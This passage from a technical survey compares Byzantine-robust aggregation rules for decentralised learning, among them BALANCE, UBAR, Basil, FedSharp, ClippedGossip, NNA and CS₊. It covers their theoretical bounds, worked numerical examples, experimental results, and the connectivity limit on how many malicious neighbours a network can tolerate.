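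### BALANCE: a radius that shrinks

BALANCE, the method of Fang and colleagues, uses only distance. After local training in round t of T, terminal i accepts neighbour j's model if

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ ≤ γ e^(−κt/T) ‖xᵢ‖.

The terminal averages the accepted models and updates its own model to αxᵢ + (1 − α) × that average. With the usual settings, γ = 0.3, κ = 1 and α = 0.5, the radius shrinks from 30% to 11% of the length of the terminal's own model, because honest models are expected to become more similar as training proceeds. The terminal doesn't need to know how many neighbours are Byzantine, and the computation per round is again of order nᵢd.

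Fang and colleagues prove a bound for convex losses and another for non-convex ones. Both assume that data come from a common source, that the honest terminals are connected, that no model is longer than ψ and that no gradient is longer than ρ. In the non-convex case, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most

2(F(x⁰) − F(x*))/(ηT) + 4Lηδ² + 4γρψ(1 − α)/η,

where δ² is the variance of the sampled gradients and x* is a point with zero gradient. The first term shrinks as fast as it would without attackers, and the authors emphasise this. The last term, however, never shrinks, and it can be enormous. With their settings for MNIST, including a step size of 0.0003, it equals 2,000ρψ. The squared gradient can't exceed ρ² anyway, so the theorem gives no information unless ρ is more than 2,000 times ψ. The last term disappears when α = 1, that is, when the terminal ignores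 its neighbours. The bound therefore doesn't show that cooperating is any better than training alone.

The experiments are much more persuasive. Four of the 20 terminals were malicious, and each terminal had ten neighbours and took 80% of its MNIST images from a single class. With BALANCE, the worst honest terminal had an error of at most 11% under all seven attacks in the main comparison, including one tailored to BALANCE using full knowledge of it. The error was 10% with plain averaging and no attack, and 29% when each terminal trained by itself. The trimmed mean's error reached 87% under the same attacks. BALANCE also withstood the tailored attack when 80% of the terminals were malicious, which trimming cannot do. Shrinking the radius helps only a little, since keeping it fixed raised the error under the tailored attack from 11% to 14%.

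### When distance and loss disagree

In the earlier example of a model that predicts y = u·v·x, the correct slope was 4. Suppose a terminal holds (2, 2), which already gives that slope, and has two neighbours. The honest one sends (1, 4), and the Byzantine one sends (2.3, 2.3).

| | Honest (1, 4) | Byzantine (2.3, 2.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from (2, 2) | 2.24 | 0.42 |
| Predicted slope | 4 | 5.29 |
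| Squared error of the slope | 0 | 1.66 |

Basil, which compares losses, would choose the honest model, (1, 4), over the false one and keep a perfect slope. BALANCE, which compares distances, would accept only the false model, (2.3, 2.3), in the first round, because its radius is 0.3 × 2.83 = 0.85. With α = 0.5, the terminal would then move to (2.15, 2.15), where the slope is 4.62. By the last round the radius would have shrunk to 0.31, which excludes (2.3, 2.3), but the attacker could send (2.2, 2.2) instead.

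UBAR makes the same error as BALANCE despite its loss test. With ρ = 1/2, it keeps only the nearest model, which is the false one, and discards the honest one before the loss test begins. The false model has a higher loss than the terminal's own, but the fallback in step 3 uses it because no other candidate remains.

Comparing models by their loss on a terminal's own data can also mislead. Suppose a model predicts ua + vb from two measurements a and b, the correct values are u = v = 1, and every example at one terminal has b = 0. The terminal holds (1.2, 1), an honest neighbour sends (1.1, 1), and a Byzantine neighbour sends (1, 50). The Byzantine model predicts this terminal's data perfectly, because v has no effect when b = 0. The honest model has some error, so Basil would adopt the Byzantine one. A distance test would favour the honest model, which is 0.1 from the terminal's own, over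 the Byzantine model, which is about 49 away.

### Can an attacker stay close and still do harm?

A single model inside BALANCE's radius can't move a terminal far, but the attacker can send another in every round. Suppose all honest terminals hold the same model x, and each has ten neighbours, two of them Byzantine. If the Byzantine neighbours send 1.3x, each honest terminal accepts all ten models, whose average is 1.06x, and averages that with its own model to get 1.03x. The honest terminals still hold identical models, and in the next round each one centres its radius on the shifted model. At 3% per round, the model would double in length in 24 rounds.

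Only the gradient steps oppose this drift, and they are small when η is small, which is why the last term of the BALANCE theorem has η in the denominator. After the first round, a terminal's own model already contains whatever the terminal accepted from its neighbours. This weakens Guo and colleagues' argument for using that model as the baseline, which is that Byzantine terminals can never manipulate it.

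Fang and colleagues reply that an attacker who adapts to evade the test has to weaken the attack. Their tailored attack, which adds small changes to honest models, raised the error on MNIST by only one percentage point. They also tried an attack designed to keep honest terminals from agreeing. BALANCE's error stayed at 10%, while UBAR's rose to 23% and the median's to 87%. These are good results, but testing particular attacks can't rule out a stronger one.

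In UBAR, Guo and colleagues use the loss stage to catch false models that pass the distance stage. But this stage checks models only on the examples in the batch, so it can miss a backdoor, because an honest terminal's data are unlikely to contain the trigger. When Fang and colleagues planted backdoors, the attack worked on 1% of the targeted MNIST images under UBAR with the usual data, but on 32% when each terminal had images from only three classes. Under BALANCE, it worked on 1% and 2% respectively.

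### What if a terminal has unusual data?

A terminal whose data cover only a few classes may compute a high loss for a good model from a neighbour whose data cover other classes. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it to future work. Elkordy and colleagues gave each of 100 terminals images from a single class, and both Basil and UBAR failed completely when the Byzantine terminals sent random values or flipped signs. They conclude that a loss test is "not meaningful" on such data.

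Their remedy is to make the data more alike by having each terminal share a small part of its images before training. Terminals pass shuffled batches round small rings, so that a recipient can't easily tell who supplied which image. If each terminal has 500 images and shares 5% of them, or 25, the exchange takes an estimated 11 seconds and at most 75 megabits per terminal. With this sharing, Basil reached about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But terminals have to send raw data to strangers, which people usually choose decentralised learning to avoid, so the paper restricts sharing to data that are not sensitive, such as photographs of landmarks. It claims protection against software and hardware faults in this setting, but a deliberate attacker could presumably add mislabelled images to the shared pool.

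Judging neighbours by distance seems to work better than judging them by loss when a terminal's data are unusual. When Fang and colleagues gave each terminal only three classes of MNIST, UBAR's error reached 42% without an attack. BALANCE's error was 10% without an attack and at most 14% with one, although its theorem doesn't cover this case. One plausible reason is that a terminal's data determine the loss directly but affect the distance only through its own model.

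The radius still has to suit the data. BALANCE did worse when κ was too large, because terminals rejected honest neighbours, and when γ was too large, because they could accept false ones. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) describes the same trade-off for ARGUS, a defence against backdoors with a similarity threshold ξ. On a network of 16 terminals with three neighbours each, two of them attackers, the calibrated threshold was 0.42. A looser threshold let in more backdoors and lowered accuracy, while a stricter one kept more backdoors out but also lowered accuracy, because terminals rejected more honest updates. Small errors in estimating ξ made little difference.

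In *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning*, Cajaraville-Aboy, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues (2024) propose WFAgg, which combines more filters and also takes into account how models change over time. They tested it only on data from a common source, so it is unclear whether the extra filters help a terminal with unusual data.

### FedSharp: averaging many models instead of picking one

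*FedSharp* reuses Basil's ring of 100 terminals with 33 attackers and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every transmitted parameter. Basil is vulnerable because it passes on a single model, so the noise builds up from hop to hop. The noise can also cause the loss test to select an attacker's model. In the "hidden" attack, a Byzantine terminal sends the average of the honest models with a large change to one parameter. The average contains less noise than any single honest model, and changing one parameter among 100,000 hardly affects the loss, so the false model often scores best.

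In FedSharp each terminal stores the latest models from the 2f = 66 terminals before it. When its turn comes, it does the following:

1. Screening. It computes the coordinate-wise median m of the 66 models. For each model θ it takes the deviation v = θ − m and the peak ratio R = √d · max|vₖ| / ‖v‖, which is large when a few parameters account for most of the deviation. It rejects the model if R > 2.5√(2 ln d).
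2. Loss ranking. It tests the remaining models on a batch of its own data and keeps the f = 33 with the lowest loss.
3. Averaging. It averages these into θ̄, which can reduce the variance of the fresh noise by a factor of up to 33.
4. Noise-aware loss. It adds a penalty λ‖∇ℓ(θ)‖² to its own loss ℓ, which favours models whose loss changes little when noise disturbs them. The weight λ grows as the step size shrinks.
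5. Proximal training. It takes five gradient steps on this new loss plus (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖². The second term holds the model near the average, so that a terminal with few classes doesn't drift too far towards its own data.

The tests covered the hidden attack and random vectors, each with data from a common source and with data that differed between terminals. On MNIST, FedSharp's accuracy was 93.5% to 94.9% and Basil's was 29.4% to 38.1%. On CIFAR-10, FedSharp's accuracy was 32.8% to 48.8% and Basil's was 10.0% to 30.5%.

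Noise explains more of the gap between Basil and FedSharp on MNIST than the attackers do. When the attackers sent random vectors, Basil rejected every false model and still deteriorated, much as it did with no attackers. Without noise, Basil's accuracy on MNIST was at most 1.3 points above FedSharp's. FedSharp also takes five gradient steps per turn, while Basil takes one. On CIFAR-10 with differing data and the hidden attack, Basil with shared images reached 31.6% against FedSharp's 33.0%, a difference that *FedSharp* calls too small to be significant in a single run.

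The screening step cut the attackers' share of the average to about 2% under the hidden attack, but it tests for exactly the kind of change that this attack makes. If an attacker spreads the change equally over k parameters and leaves the others at the median, the peak ratio is √(d/k). The CIFAR-10 threshold of 12.08 corresponds to a model with about 118,000 parameters, so a change spread over about 810 of them, less than 1%, would pass the screening. The loss ranking might still catch it, but the experiments did not include such an attack.

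The guarantee can also fail if all 33 attackers are among a terminal's 66 predecessors, because half of the models it stores are then false. *FedSharp* assumes that the median still stays near the honest models, but that requires an honest majority. Suppose that, for one parameter, 33 honest models have values near 0 and 33 false ones have 1,000. The median is then about 500, and every model deviates from it by about 500. If the models are otherwise similar, none passes the screen, and the algorithm then skips the screening altogether. *FedSharp* points out that storing 67 models would restore the honest majority. In a random order, a terminal has on average 22 attackers among its 66 predecessors, and the chance that any given honest terminal has all 33 is about four in a hundred million. The risk would be greater if an attacker could influence the order.

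### What does it cost to judge every neighbour?

For each candidate, a loss test needs a forward pass, which means running the model on every example in the batch. Guo and colleagues measured the time per round on CIFAR-10 with 30 terminals, each linked to about 12 others.

| Method | Time to combine the models |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.05 s |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.26 s |
| BRIDGE | 0.43 s |
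| UBAR | 0.55 s |
| Krum | 4.36 s |
| Bulyan | 16.22 s |

Computing the gradient took only about 0.05 seconds, so UBAR spent more than ten times as long judging neighbours as it did training. It was still only slightly slower than BRIDGE, which has no loss test, because UBAR's distance stage leaves only about five models to run.

FedSharp can't save much in this way, because its screening is meant to remove only models with an obvious peak. With up to 66 models and a batch of 80 images, a terminal evaluates as many as 5,280 images to choose its starting point, then trains on 400. Storing 66 models takes only about 31 megabytes for the CIFAR-10 network, but would take 264 megabytes for a model with a million parameters. FedSharp makes 6,600 model transfers in one trip round the ring, compared with 1,000 for Basil with S = 10. Basil would need 3,400 to guarantee that every terminal receives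 an honest model.

Another reason both ring methods are slow is that only one terminal trains at a time. Elkordy and colleagues therefore propose Basil+, which splits the terminals into groups that train in parallel, each on its own ring, and then combines the results. By their formula, if sending a model, testing the candidates and taking a gradient step all take the same time, 400 terminals in 16 groups need 1.5 times as long as 25 terminals in one group.

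BALANCE avoids forward passes, but a terminal still has to download a whole model before it can measure the distance. *Screen Before You Fetch* (2025) finds this drawback in all the similarity filters it reviews and proposes SketchGuard, in which neighbours first exchange compressed summaries called sketches. A terminal compares the sketches, fetches only the models that look acceptable, and then checks those exactly. This saves traffic only for the neighbours it rejects, so if every terminal is honest and the models are similar, terminals still download all their neighbours' full models.

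## How can gossip limit the influence of each neighbour?

UBAR, Basil and BALANCE either use a neighbour's whole model or reject it. A terminal can also let every neighbour pull on its model and limit the strength of each pull. The pulls become visible when gossip is written as a sum of differences:

xᵢ ← xᵢ − s Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ).

The weights wᵢⱼ are the same in both directions, and the communication step s scales all the differences between a node's model and its neighbours' models. Without attackers, this is ordinary gossip. A secure version limits the differences before adding them up, whereas BRIDGE computes a robust average of the models themselves.

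### Why differences?

Suppose three honest terminals in a line hold 0, 3 and 0, so their average is 1. If each takes the plain average of its own model and its neighbours', the ends move to 1.5 and the middle to 1. With repetition, all three approach 9/7, or about 1.29, because the middle terminal's value enters three averages and each end's value only two. Gaucher and colleagues object to this bias on sparse graphs. A more robust average can't remove it, because it still estimates the local average, which is itself biased.

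If the terminals now add differences, with a total factor of 1/3 on each link, the value at each end rises by 1 and the middle value falls by 2, so all three terminals hold exactly 1 after one round. On each link, one terminal gains what the other loses, as in plain gossip with symmetric weights.

This balance still holds when the differences are limited, provided that both ends of a link apply the same limit. In the earlier ring of nine terminals, three neighbouring terminals held 9, the others held 0, and trimming left every value unchanged. If the terminals instead reduce any difference larger than 3 to 3, again with a factor of 1/3, the two outer 9s fall to 8, the zeros next to them rise to 1, and the total is still 27. As the terminals repeat this step, all nine values approach the true average of 3.

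When an honest terminal moves towards a Byzantine neighbour's value, the neighbour makes no offsetting change, so the average of the honest terminals shifts. The limit on each neighbour's influence must keep that shift small.

### ClippedGossip

He and colleagues use the update

xᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ + Clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ)),

where the weights add up to one and Clip shortens a vector to length τᵢ if it is longer than that. A neighbour with a distant model still has some influence, but no more than a neighbour at distance τᵢ in the same direction.

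The radius τᵢ is hard to choose. A fixed radius only slows an attacker down. In the ring of five from the first section, four honest terminals hold the correct value 0 and the fifth sends 90 to both neighbours in every round. With a radius of 3 and weights of 1/3, the fifth terminal can move each neighbour by only 1 per round, instead of by 30 in the first round. But the honest average still rises by half a unit per round, and within 200 rounds every honest terminal is close to 90.

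The radius therefore has to shrink as the honest models come together. The theory of ClippedGossip uses

τᵢ = √((1/b) Σ wᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²), summed over terminal i's honest neighbours.

In the ring, all honest terminals agree at the start, so the radius is 0 and the attacker has no effect.

With this kind of radius, He and colleagues prove a bound on a single step. Let D be the root-mean-square distance of the honest models from their average. After the step, their distance from that old average is at most

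(1 − γ + c√b) D,

and the average itself has moved by at most c√b·D. The constant c is the same for every network, and γ is the spectral gap of the honest network, which is the share of the disagreement that plain gossip among honest terminals is sure to remove. With b = 0 the bound is the usual one for plain gossip. If γ is smaller than c√b, the theorem no longer promises any progress.

A terminal can't compute the radius from the formula, because it doesn't know which neighbours are honest. In their experiments, He and colleagues instead used a practical rule that bases the radius on the closest neighbours, counting as many as should be honest. They report that small changes in the radius made little difference, but Gaucher and colleagues point out that no theory supports the rule.

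### Nearest neighbours and outlier scissors

Discarding the most distant models is simpler than clipping them. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead*, call this Nearest Neighbour Averaging (NNA), and it is the combining step of their method MoNNA. All n terminals can reach each other, but messages may be late. A terminal can't wait for everybody, since up to f Byzantine terminals may never send anything, so it does the following:

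1. It waits until it has n − f − 1 models from others.
2. It discards the f models farthest from its own.
3. It averages the rest with its own model.

With 11 terminals and f = 1, a terminal waits for nine models, drops one and averages the remaining eight with its own. Terminals send their models through a signed broadcast protocol that prevents a Byzantine terminal from sending different models to different terminals.

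Unlike Krum and the trimmed mean, NNA has each terminal measure distances from its own model, so a distant cluster of false models can't pull an honest terminal far away if its honest neighbours are close by. One round of NNA reduces the variance of the honest models to at most 9.88f/(n − f) of its old value, and the squared shift of their average is at most 9f/(n − f) times that old variance. The variance is guaranteed to fall by only 1.2% with one Byzantine terminal among 11, but by 90% with one among 101. The theorem requires n ≥ 11f. With several exchanges after each gradient step, MoNNA can tolerate almost n/5 Byzantine terminals, but the proof then requires many more gradients.

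Iterative Outlier Scissors (IOS), which Wu, Chen and Ling proposed in 2023, also discards models and was designed for sparse networks. For each Byzantine neighbour it allows for, a terminal averages the models it still has and removes the one farthest from that average. It then averages the models that remain. If the models are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 6 and 100, the average is 22.4, so the terminal removes 100. If it allows for two Byzantine neighbours, it then removes 6, which is farthest from the new average of 3. According to Gaucher and colleagues, the guarantee of IOS weakens as the number of honest terminals grows, even if the number of attackers stays the same.

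### One update for both rules

ClippedGossip and NNA look different, but Gaucher and colleagues show that both fit the update

xᵢ ← xᵢ − s F(differences xᵢ − xⱼ, with their weights wᵢⱼ),

where F is some robust replacement for the weighted sum. If F discards the longest differences up to a total weight of b, the update is NNA on a fully connected network with equal weights. If F clips them at the radius in the theory of ClippedGossip, the update is ClippedGossip.

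The framework needs only one property of F. Call the differences zⱼ, and let S be any set of neighbours such that those outside S have a total weight of at most b. Then F is a (b,ρ)-robust sum if

‖F − Σ wⱼzⱼ‖² ≤ ρb Σ wⱼ‖zⱼ‖²,

with both sums over S. Since the terminal doesn't know who is honest, the inequality has to hold for every possible S, including the set of honest neighbours. The constant ρ measures the quality of the rule, and smaller is better. When the honest neighbours all agree with the terminal, the right-hand side is zero, so F can't move it at all. This also rules out clipping at a fixed radius.

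The definition lets researchers reuse server rules. The trimmed mean, the median, the geometric median and Krum satisfy it, with suitable constants, when a terminal applies them to differences. In this form they can work without a server if the network has enough links.

Gaucher and colleagues propose a rule called CS₊. When all weights are 1, it shortens every difference longer than the 2b-th longest to that length. They prove ρ = 2 for CS₊ and ρ = 4 for discarding. The ClippedGossip radius also gives ρ = 4, even though it uses information that no terminal has.

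For example, suppose b = 1 and a terminal's differences have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 100. Discarding removes the longest, while CS₊ clips it to the second-longest length, 3. If the first three are honest and all four differences point the same way, the honest sum is 6. Discarding returns exactly that, and CS₊ returns 9.

CS₊ looks worse in this example, but a sensible attacker wouldn't send 100. If it sent a difference of length 2.9 in the opposite direction, the longest difference would be the honest one of length 3, so discarding would remove an honest neighbour and keep the attacker.

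| Rule | False difference 100 | False difference −2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct honest sum | 6 | 6 |
| Plain sum | 106 | 3.1 |
| Discard the longest | 6 | 0.1 |
| CS₊ | 9 | 3 |
| ClippedGossip | 9.74 | 3.1 |

Discarding has an error of 5.9 in the last column, about twice that of either form of clipping. Under discarding, the attacker both adds a false pull and causes an honest one to be lost, whereas CS₊ keeps the honest pull almost intact.

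### What does one step achieve?

How much a step helps depends on how well the honest terminals are connected. The framework measures this with the algebraic connectivity μ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the honest network's Laplacian. The Laplacian is a matrix with the total weight of each terminal's links on the diagonal and −wᵢⱼ elsewhere. If only a few links connect two large parts of the network, μ₂ is small. If all |H| honest terminals are linked to each other with weight 1, μ₂ and the largest eigenvalue, μ_max, both equal |H|.

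Let V be the mean squared distance of the honest models from their average x̄. If 2ρb ≤ μ₂ and s is at most 1/μ_max, then after one step with a (b,ρ)-robust sum

(1/|H|) Σ‖xᵢ⁺ − x̄‖² ≤ (1 − s(μ₂ − 2ρb)) V,

‖x̄⁺ − x̄‖² ≤ 2ρbs V,

where the plus sign marks values after the step and the sum runs over the honest terminals. The first line bounds the total error, measured from the old honest average. The second bounds the bias, which is how far the attackers have moved that average. Without attackers b is 0, and the bias disappears.

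The next table gives the first bound for a fully linked network with one Byzantine terminal, weights of 1 and the largest permitted s.

| Honest terminals | Error left after discarding | Error left after CS₊ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | no guarantee | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 40% |
| 100 | 8% | 4% |

These are worst-case limits, and a real attack may achieve less. The bound for discarding is much better than the one in the original analysis of NNA, which guaranteed removing only 1.2% of the variance for ten honest terminals and one Byzantine one. But part of the difference comes from assuming that all messages arrive on time. To handle late messages, Gaucher and colleagues let a terminal go ahead once its missing neighbours weigh at most b in total, which at most doubles ρ.

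Repeating the step brings the honest models as close together as desired, but the bias builds up. With ten honest terminals and CS₊, the error after one step is at most 0.4V. If the terminals repeat the step until they agree, the theoretical limit on the squared distance their average can drift is almost 3V, so they could agree on a value worse than the ones they started with. With 100 honest terminals, the same limit is 0.06V. Repeating the step is therefore safer when honest links far outnumber Byzantine ones.

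### What does a terminal have to know?

| Rule | Needed in advance |
|---|---|
| ClippedGossip, as proved | b, and which neighbours are honest |
| ClippedGossip, as used | b, and the number of honest neighbours |
| NNA | f and n |
| IOS | the largest number of Byzantine neighbours |
| CS₊ | b |

So CS₊ needs no secret information, but it needs a correct upper limit b. Suppose a terminal assumes b = 1 but has two Byzantine neighbours, and the differences have lengths 1, 2, 100 and 100. The second-longest length is 100, so CS₊ clips nothing. Discarding still leaves one false difference of length 100. Setting b too high avoids this problem but reduces the influence of honest neighbours, as trimming too much does.

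The communication step s is less of a problem. In general, its upper limit depends on the whole network, but with the weights 1/(1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ)) from the first section, s = 1/2 is always small enough. A Byzantine neighbour can lie about its number of links dⱼ, but terminal i uses the larger of dᵢ and dⱼ, so the lie can't raise the neighbour's weight above 1/(1 + dᵢ).

### Momentum leaves attackers less room to hide

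All these rules tolerate false vectors that are no farther away than the honest ones. With stochastic gradients, honest vectors differ partly because of sampling noise, and A Little Is Enough, the attack described earlier, exploits these differences.

Both He and colleagues and Farhadkhani and colleagues reduce the noise with momentum, which is a running average of each terminal's gradients:

mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ.

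The terminal then takes its step along mᵢ instead of the latest gradient gᵢ. If the noise in different rounds is independent, its standard deviation eventually falls to √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) times its original value, which is about 23% for β = 0.9 and 7% for β = 0.99. In the latter case, an attacker that has to stay within the noise can deviate only about a fourteenth as far as before.

Without momentum, the error bound from Farhadkhani and colleagues includes a term of order (f/n)σ², where σ² is the variance of the sampled gradients, and further training doesn't reduce it. With momentum, this term shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds. To reach the same accuracy as without attackers, each honest terminal has to compute about 1 + f times as many gradients.

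More momentum isn't always better. With β = 0.99, the gradients in the average are typically about 100 rounds old, and the terminal computed them on models it no longer holds. Without a server, terminals also hold different models and so compute different gradients. Their momenta then drift apart, which drives the models further apart. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that a small enough learning rate keeps both kinds of drift under control. Momentum doesn't remove differences caused by the terminals' data, which don't average out over time and leave a permanent error floor.

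### Which rule does best in practice?

Three teams have compared these rules, and each found that its own did best. The set-ups explain some of the disagreement.

In their first experiment, He and colleagues included no attackers. They joined two tightly connected groups of terminals by a single link and gave one group the MNIST digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9. Each group needed the link to learn the other half of the digits. The geometric median, the trimmed mean and UBAR reached only 50% accuracy because the terminal at each end of the link discarded the one message that differed from the rest. ClippedGossip matched plain gossip. Adding one more random link sped up ClippedGossip but left the other three methods at 50%.

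In a related test on CIFAR-10, all terminals had data from a common source. With the geometric median and the trimmed mean, the two groups trained good but incompatible models. The average model within each group was over 80% accurate, but the average model across both groups was less than 30% accurate.

This is good evidence against the other rules but weaker evidence for ClippedGossip. With b = 0, its formula gives an infinite radius, which turns it into plain gossip. If a terminal must allow for even one attacker, relying on a lone link is riskier, because a Byzantine terminal could pretend to be the entrance to another group.

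The same team then tested ClippedGossip under attack on two networks: a small-world network with ten honest terminals and a torus (a grid whose edges wrap around) with nine. Each network also had two attackers, and the MNIST data differed between terminals. The attackers flipped labels, flipped bits, used the "A Little Is Enough" attack or reversed the direction of the honest update. ClippedGossip performed best in every test, and the geometric median came second.

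Farhadkhani and colleagues got the opposite result for ClippedGossip on a fully connected network. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 16 terminals, three of them Byzantine, and mildly different data. They made the false messages arrive first, so late messages were always honest. Under all four attacks, MoNNA was almost as accurate as training without attackers. ClippedGossip did comparably well when the attackers flipped labels, but its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, when they flipped signs or reversed the honest average. BRIDGE stayed at about 10% under every attack.

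This experiment compares complete methods, so these failures don't show that NNA is a better rule than clipping. Gaucher and colleagues note that the experiment used a fixed radius for ClippedGossip, which the ring example shows to be unsafe. MoNNA used momentum with β = 0.99 while BRIDGE used none, so some of MoNNA's advantage may come from momentum alone.

For a fairer comparison, Gaucher and colleagues gave every rule the same momentum and used ClippedGossip with its adaptive radius. Their main network had two fully linked groups of 13 honest terminals, with enough links between the groups to make μ₂ 16. Each honest terminal had between one and 11 Byzantine neighbours. They trained on MNIST for 300 rounds under four attacks, with data that differed strongly between terminals.

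They also designed the attacks more carefully. If a false vector is too long, a discarding rule removes it and the attack has no effect. So for each honest terminal, they searched for the length that caused the largest error in its update. CS₊ was highly resilient, while ClippedGossip, NNA's rule of discarding and IOS all did worse, especially under a new attack that pushes the two groups apart. This agrees with the theory, which guarantees progress on this network with up to three Byzantine neighbours for CS₊ and only one for discarding. But each learning experiment used a single random seed, so small differences between the rules mean little. The tests of plain averaging, without learning, used six seeds.

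### Gradient tracking with edge dropout

Clipping can also protect gradient tracking, the training method that Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues (2026) start from in *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout*. Besides its model, each terminal keeps a tracker yᵢ, a vector that estimates the network's average gradient. In each round, the terminal averages its neighbours' trackers with its own, adds the change in its own gradient since the last round, and then moves its model along yᵢ. Without attackers and with exact gradients, terminals with different data can reach the exact optimum even with a constant step size.

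Each terminal now sends two vectors, so an attacker has two ways in. The tracker is the more dangerous one, because terminals add only changes to it and never correct an old error. The method has three defences:

1. Clipping. A terminal pulls every incoming model and tracker to within a fixed distance τ of its own.
2. Edge dropout. The two ends of a link use a shared random number to decide whether to use the link in this round. If they drop it, each gives the link's weight to its own vector.
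3. A leak. The terminal multiplies the old tracker by 0.9 before adding the new information, and adjusts the gradient change to match.

Because τ is the same for everyone, the clipped differences between honest terminals cancel exactly, as in the ring of nine. They still cancel under dropout, since both ends drop the link together. ClippedGossip and CS₊ let each terminal choose its own radius, so the limit adapts to the honest models, but the differences no longer cancel exactly.

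The chance of keeping a link depends on a trust score. For the models, the score is

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (½(‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖²) + a small constant),

and there is a similar one for the trackers. Each is at most 4, so the sum S is at most 8. In the experiments, terminals always kept a link with S ≤ 3 and otherwise kept it with probability e^(−(S−3)). A neighbour that sends the exact negative of both vectors scores almost 8, so the link survives in only about 0.7% of rounds. Adding the two scores prevents an attacker from sending a false model together with a perfect tracker and keeping full trust.

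The leak limits how far errors can build up. Without it, attackers who can push the average tracker by up to ζ per round could push it by up to 100ζ over 100 rounds. With the leak, the total never exceeds 0.9ζ/0.1 = 9ζ, but terminals also lose some honest information.

The test network had 20 terminals, four of them Byzantine, and each terminal had four links. The terminals trained a linear classifier on MNIST for 30 epochs, and their data differed considerably from one terminal to another.

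| Attack | Trimmed mean | Clipping and dropout | With the leak as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flip | 82.6% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| A Little Is Enough | 84.0% | 5.9% | 88.3% |
| Reversed honest update | 84.6% | 84.2% | 86.7% |

The full method beats the trimmed mean by 2.1 to 4.3 percentage points. The drop to 5.9% shows that the leak is essential and that dropout can't replace it. Under A Little Is Enough, terminals kept 33% of their links to Byzantine neighbours and only 21% of their links to honest ones, so the trust score favoured the attackers. Dropout worked better against flipped signs, where terminals kept 2.6% of the Byzantine links, but only 13% of the honest ones. Dezhboro and colleagues attribute this to noise in the trackers, which doesn't fade when the step size is constant, and recommend a more tolerant threshold.

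The theory gives little support to these results. It covers strongly convex losses, and the experiments exceeded its limits on the step size and on the weight of Byzantine neighbours. Even if the bound applied, it would include the term 36ζ²/(α²μ²), where α is the step size and μ the curvature of the loss. With α = 0.05, μ = 0.01, τ = 1.5 and a Byzantine weight of 1/5, this term allows a squared distance of about 13 million from the best model. The experiments are more encouraging, but they compare the method only with the trimmed mean and undefended gradient tracking, not with ClippedGossip, NNA or CS₊.

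## How many Byzantine neighbours can a network withstand?

The guarantee for CS₊ in the previous section holds only when 4b is smaller than μ₂, the algebraic connectivity of the honest network. A better rule might tolerate more Byzantine neighbours, but Gaucher and colleagues prove that no guarantee stated in terms of μ₂ and b can hold once 2b reaches μ₂.

### What algebraic connectivity measures

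μ₂ is the smallest value that a certain ratio can take when each honest terminal is given a number, and the numbers add up to zero but are not all zero. The numerator is the sum, over all links, of the link's weight times the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends. The denominator is the sum of the squared numbers.

The choice that gives this ratio puts high numbers on one side of the network's weakest point and low numbers on the other. Suppose ten honest terminals form two groups of five, and each terminal has links of weight 1 to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other. If one group gets +1 and the other −1, only the five links between the groups have different numbers at their ends. Each contributes 2² = 4, so the ratio is 20/10 = 2. No other choice gives a smaller ratio, so μ₂ is 2. If each terminal has k partners in the other group instead of one, μ₂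 is 2k, however large the groups are.

A fully linked network of ten has μ₂ = 10, because every choice of numbers gives that value. In a ring of ten, the best choice rises and falls in a single wave around the ring, which gives μ₂ = 2 − 2cos 36°, or about 0.38.

### Why the limit is 2b = μ₂

The theorem concerns a modest requirement. After the terminals communicate, the mean squared distance between the honest models and the original honest average must have shrunk by some fixed factor r < 1.

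The proof uses three groups, A, B and C, with m terminals each. Every terminal is linked to its whole group and to k terminals in each of the other two. One group is entirely Byzantine, but the honest terminals don't know which.

1. Suppose A and B report 0 and C reports 1. If C is the Byzantine group, all honest terminals already hold 0 and their error is zero. The promise then requires it to stay zero, so A must keep its 0. If B is the Byzantine group, A receives the same messages and must act in the same way. So a group never moves while one of the other two agrees with it.
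2. Now suppose A and B are honest, A holds 0 and B holds 1. C tells A that it holds 0 and tells B that it holds 1. Both honest groups now have another group that agrees with them, so neither moves and the error doesn't shrink.

Each honest terminal has k Byzantine neighbours, so b = k, and the honest network has μ₂ = 2k. The failure therefore happens exactly at 2b = μ₂.

Having more honest neighbours doesn't help. With m = 1,000 and k = 8, each honest terminal has 1,007 honest neighbours and only eight Byzantine ones, and still nobody can move. The reason is that 999 of the honest neighbours belong to the terminal's own group and hold the same value as it does. Only eight bring news from the other honest group, and eight Byzantine neighbours contradict them. (The proof depends on C's two stories staying separate. If terminals signed their messages and passed them on, A and B could compare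 what C had told them.)

In a fully linked network with weights of 1, μ₂ equals the number of honest terminals and b equals the number of Byzantine ones. The limit therefore requires honest terminals to outnumber Byzantine ones by more than two to one, so fewer than a third of all terminals can be Byzantine, as in the Byzantine generals problem. CS₊ needs a ratio of more than four to one, so it tolerates just under a fifth.

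The table gives the largest number of Byzantine neighbours per honest terminal for several networks of ten honest terminals, again with weights of 1.

| Honest network | μ₂ | Allowed by the limit | Guaranteed by CS₊ | Guaranteed by discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups of five, one partner each | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups of five, three partners each | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
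| Fully linked | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

CS₊ falls short of the limit. A version that uses the identities of the honest neighbours reaches it, but Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether a rule without that information can.

### Beyond the limit, failure is possible but not certain

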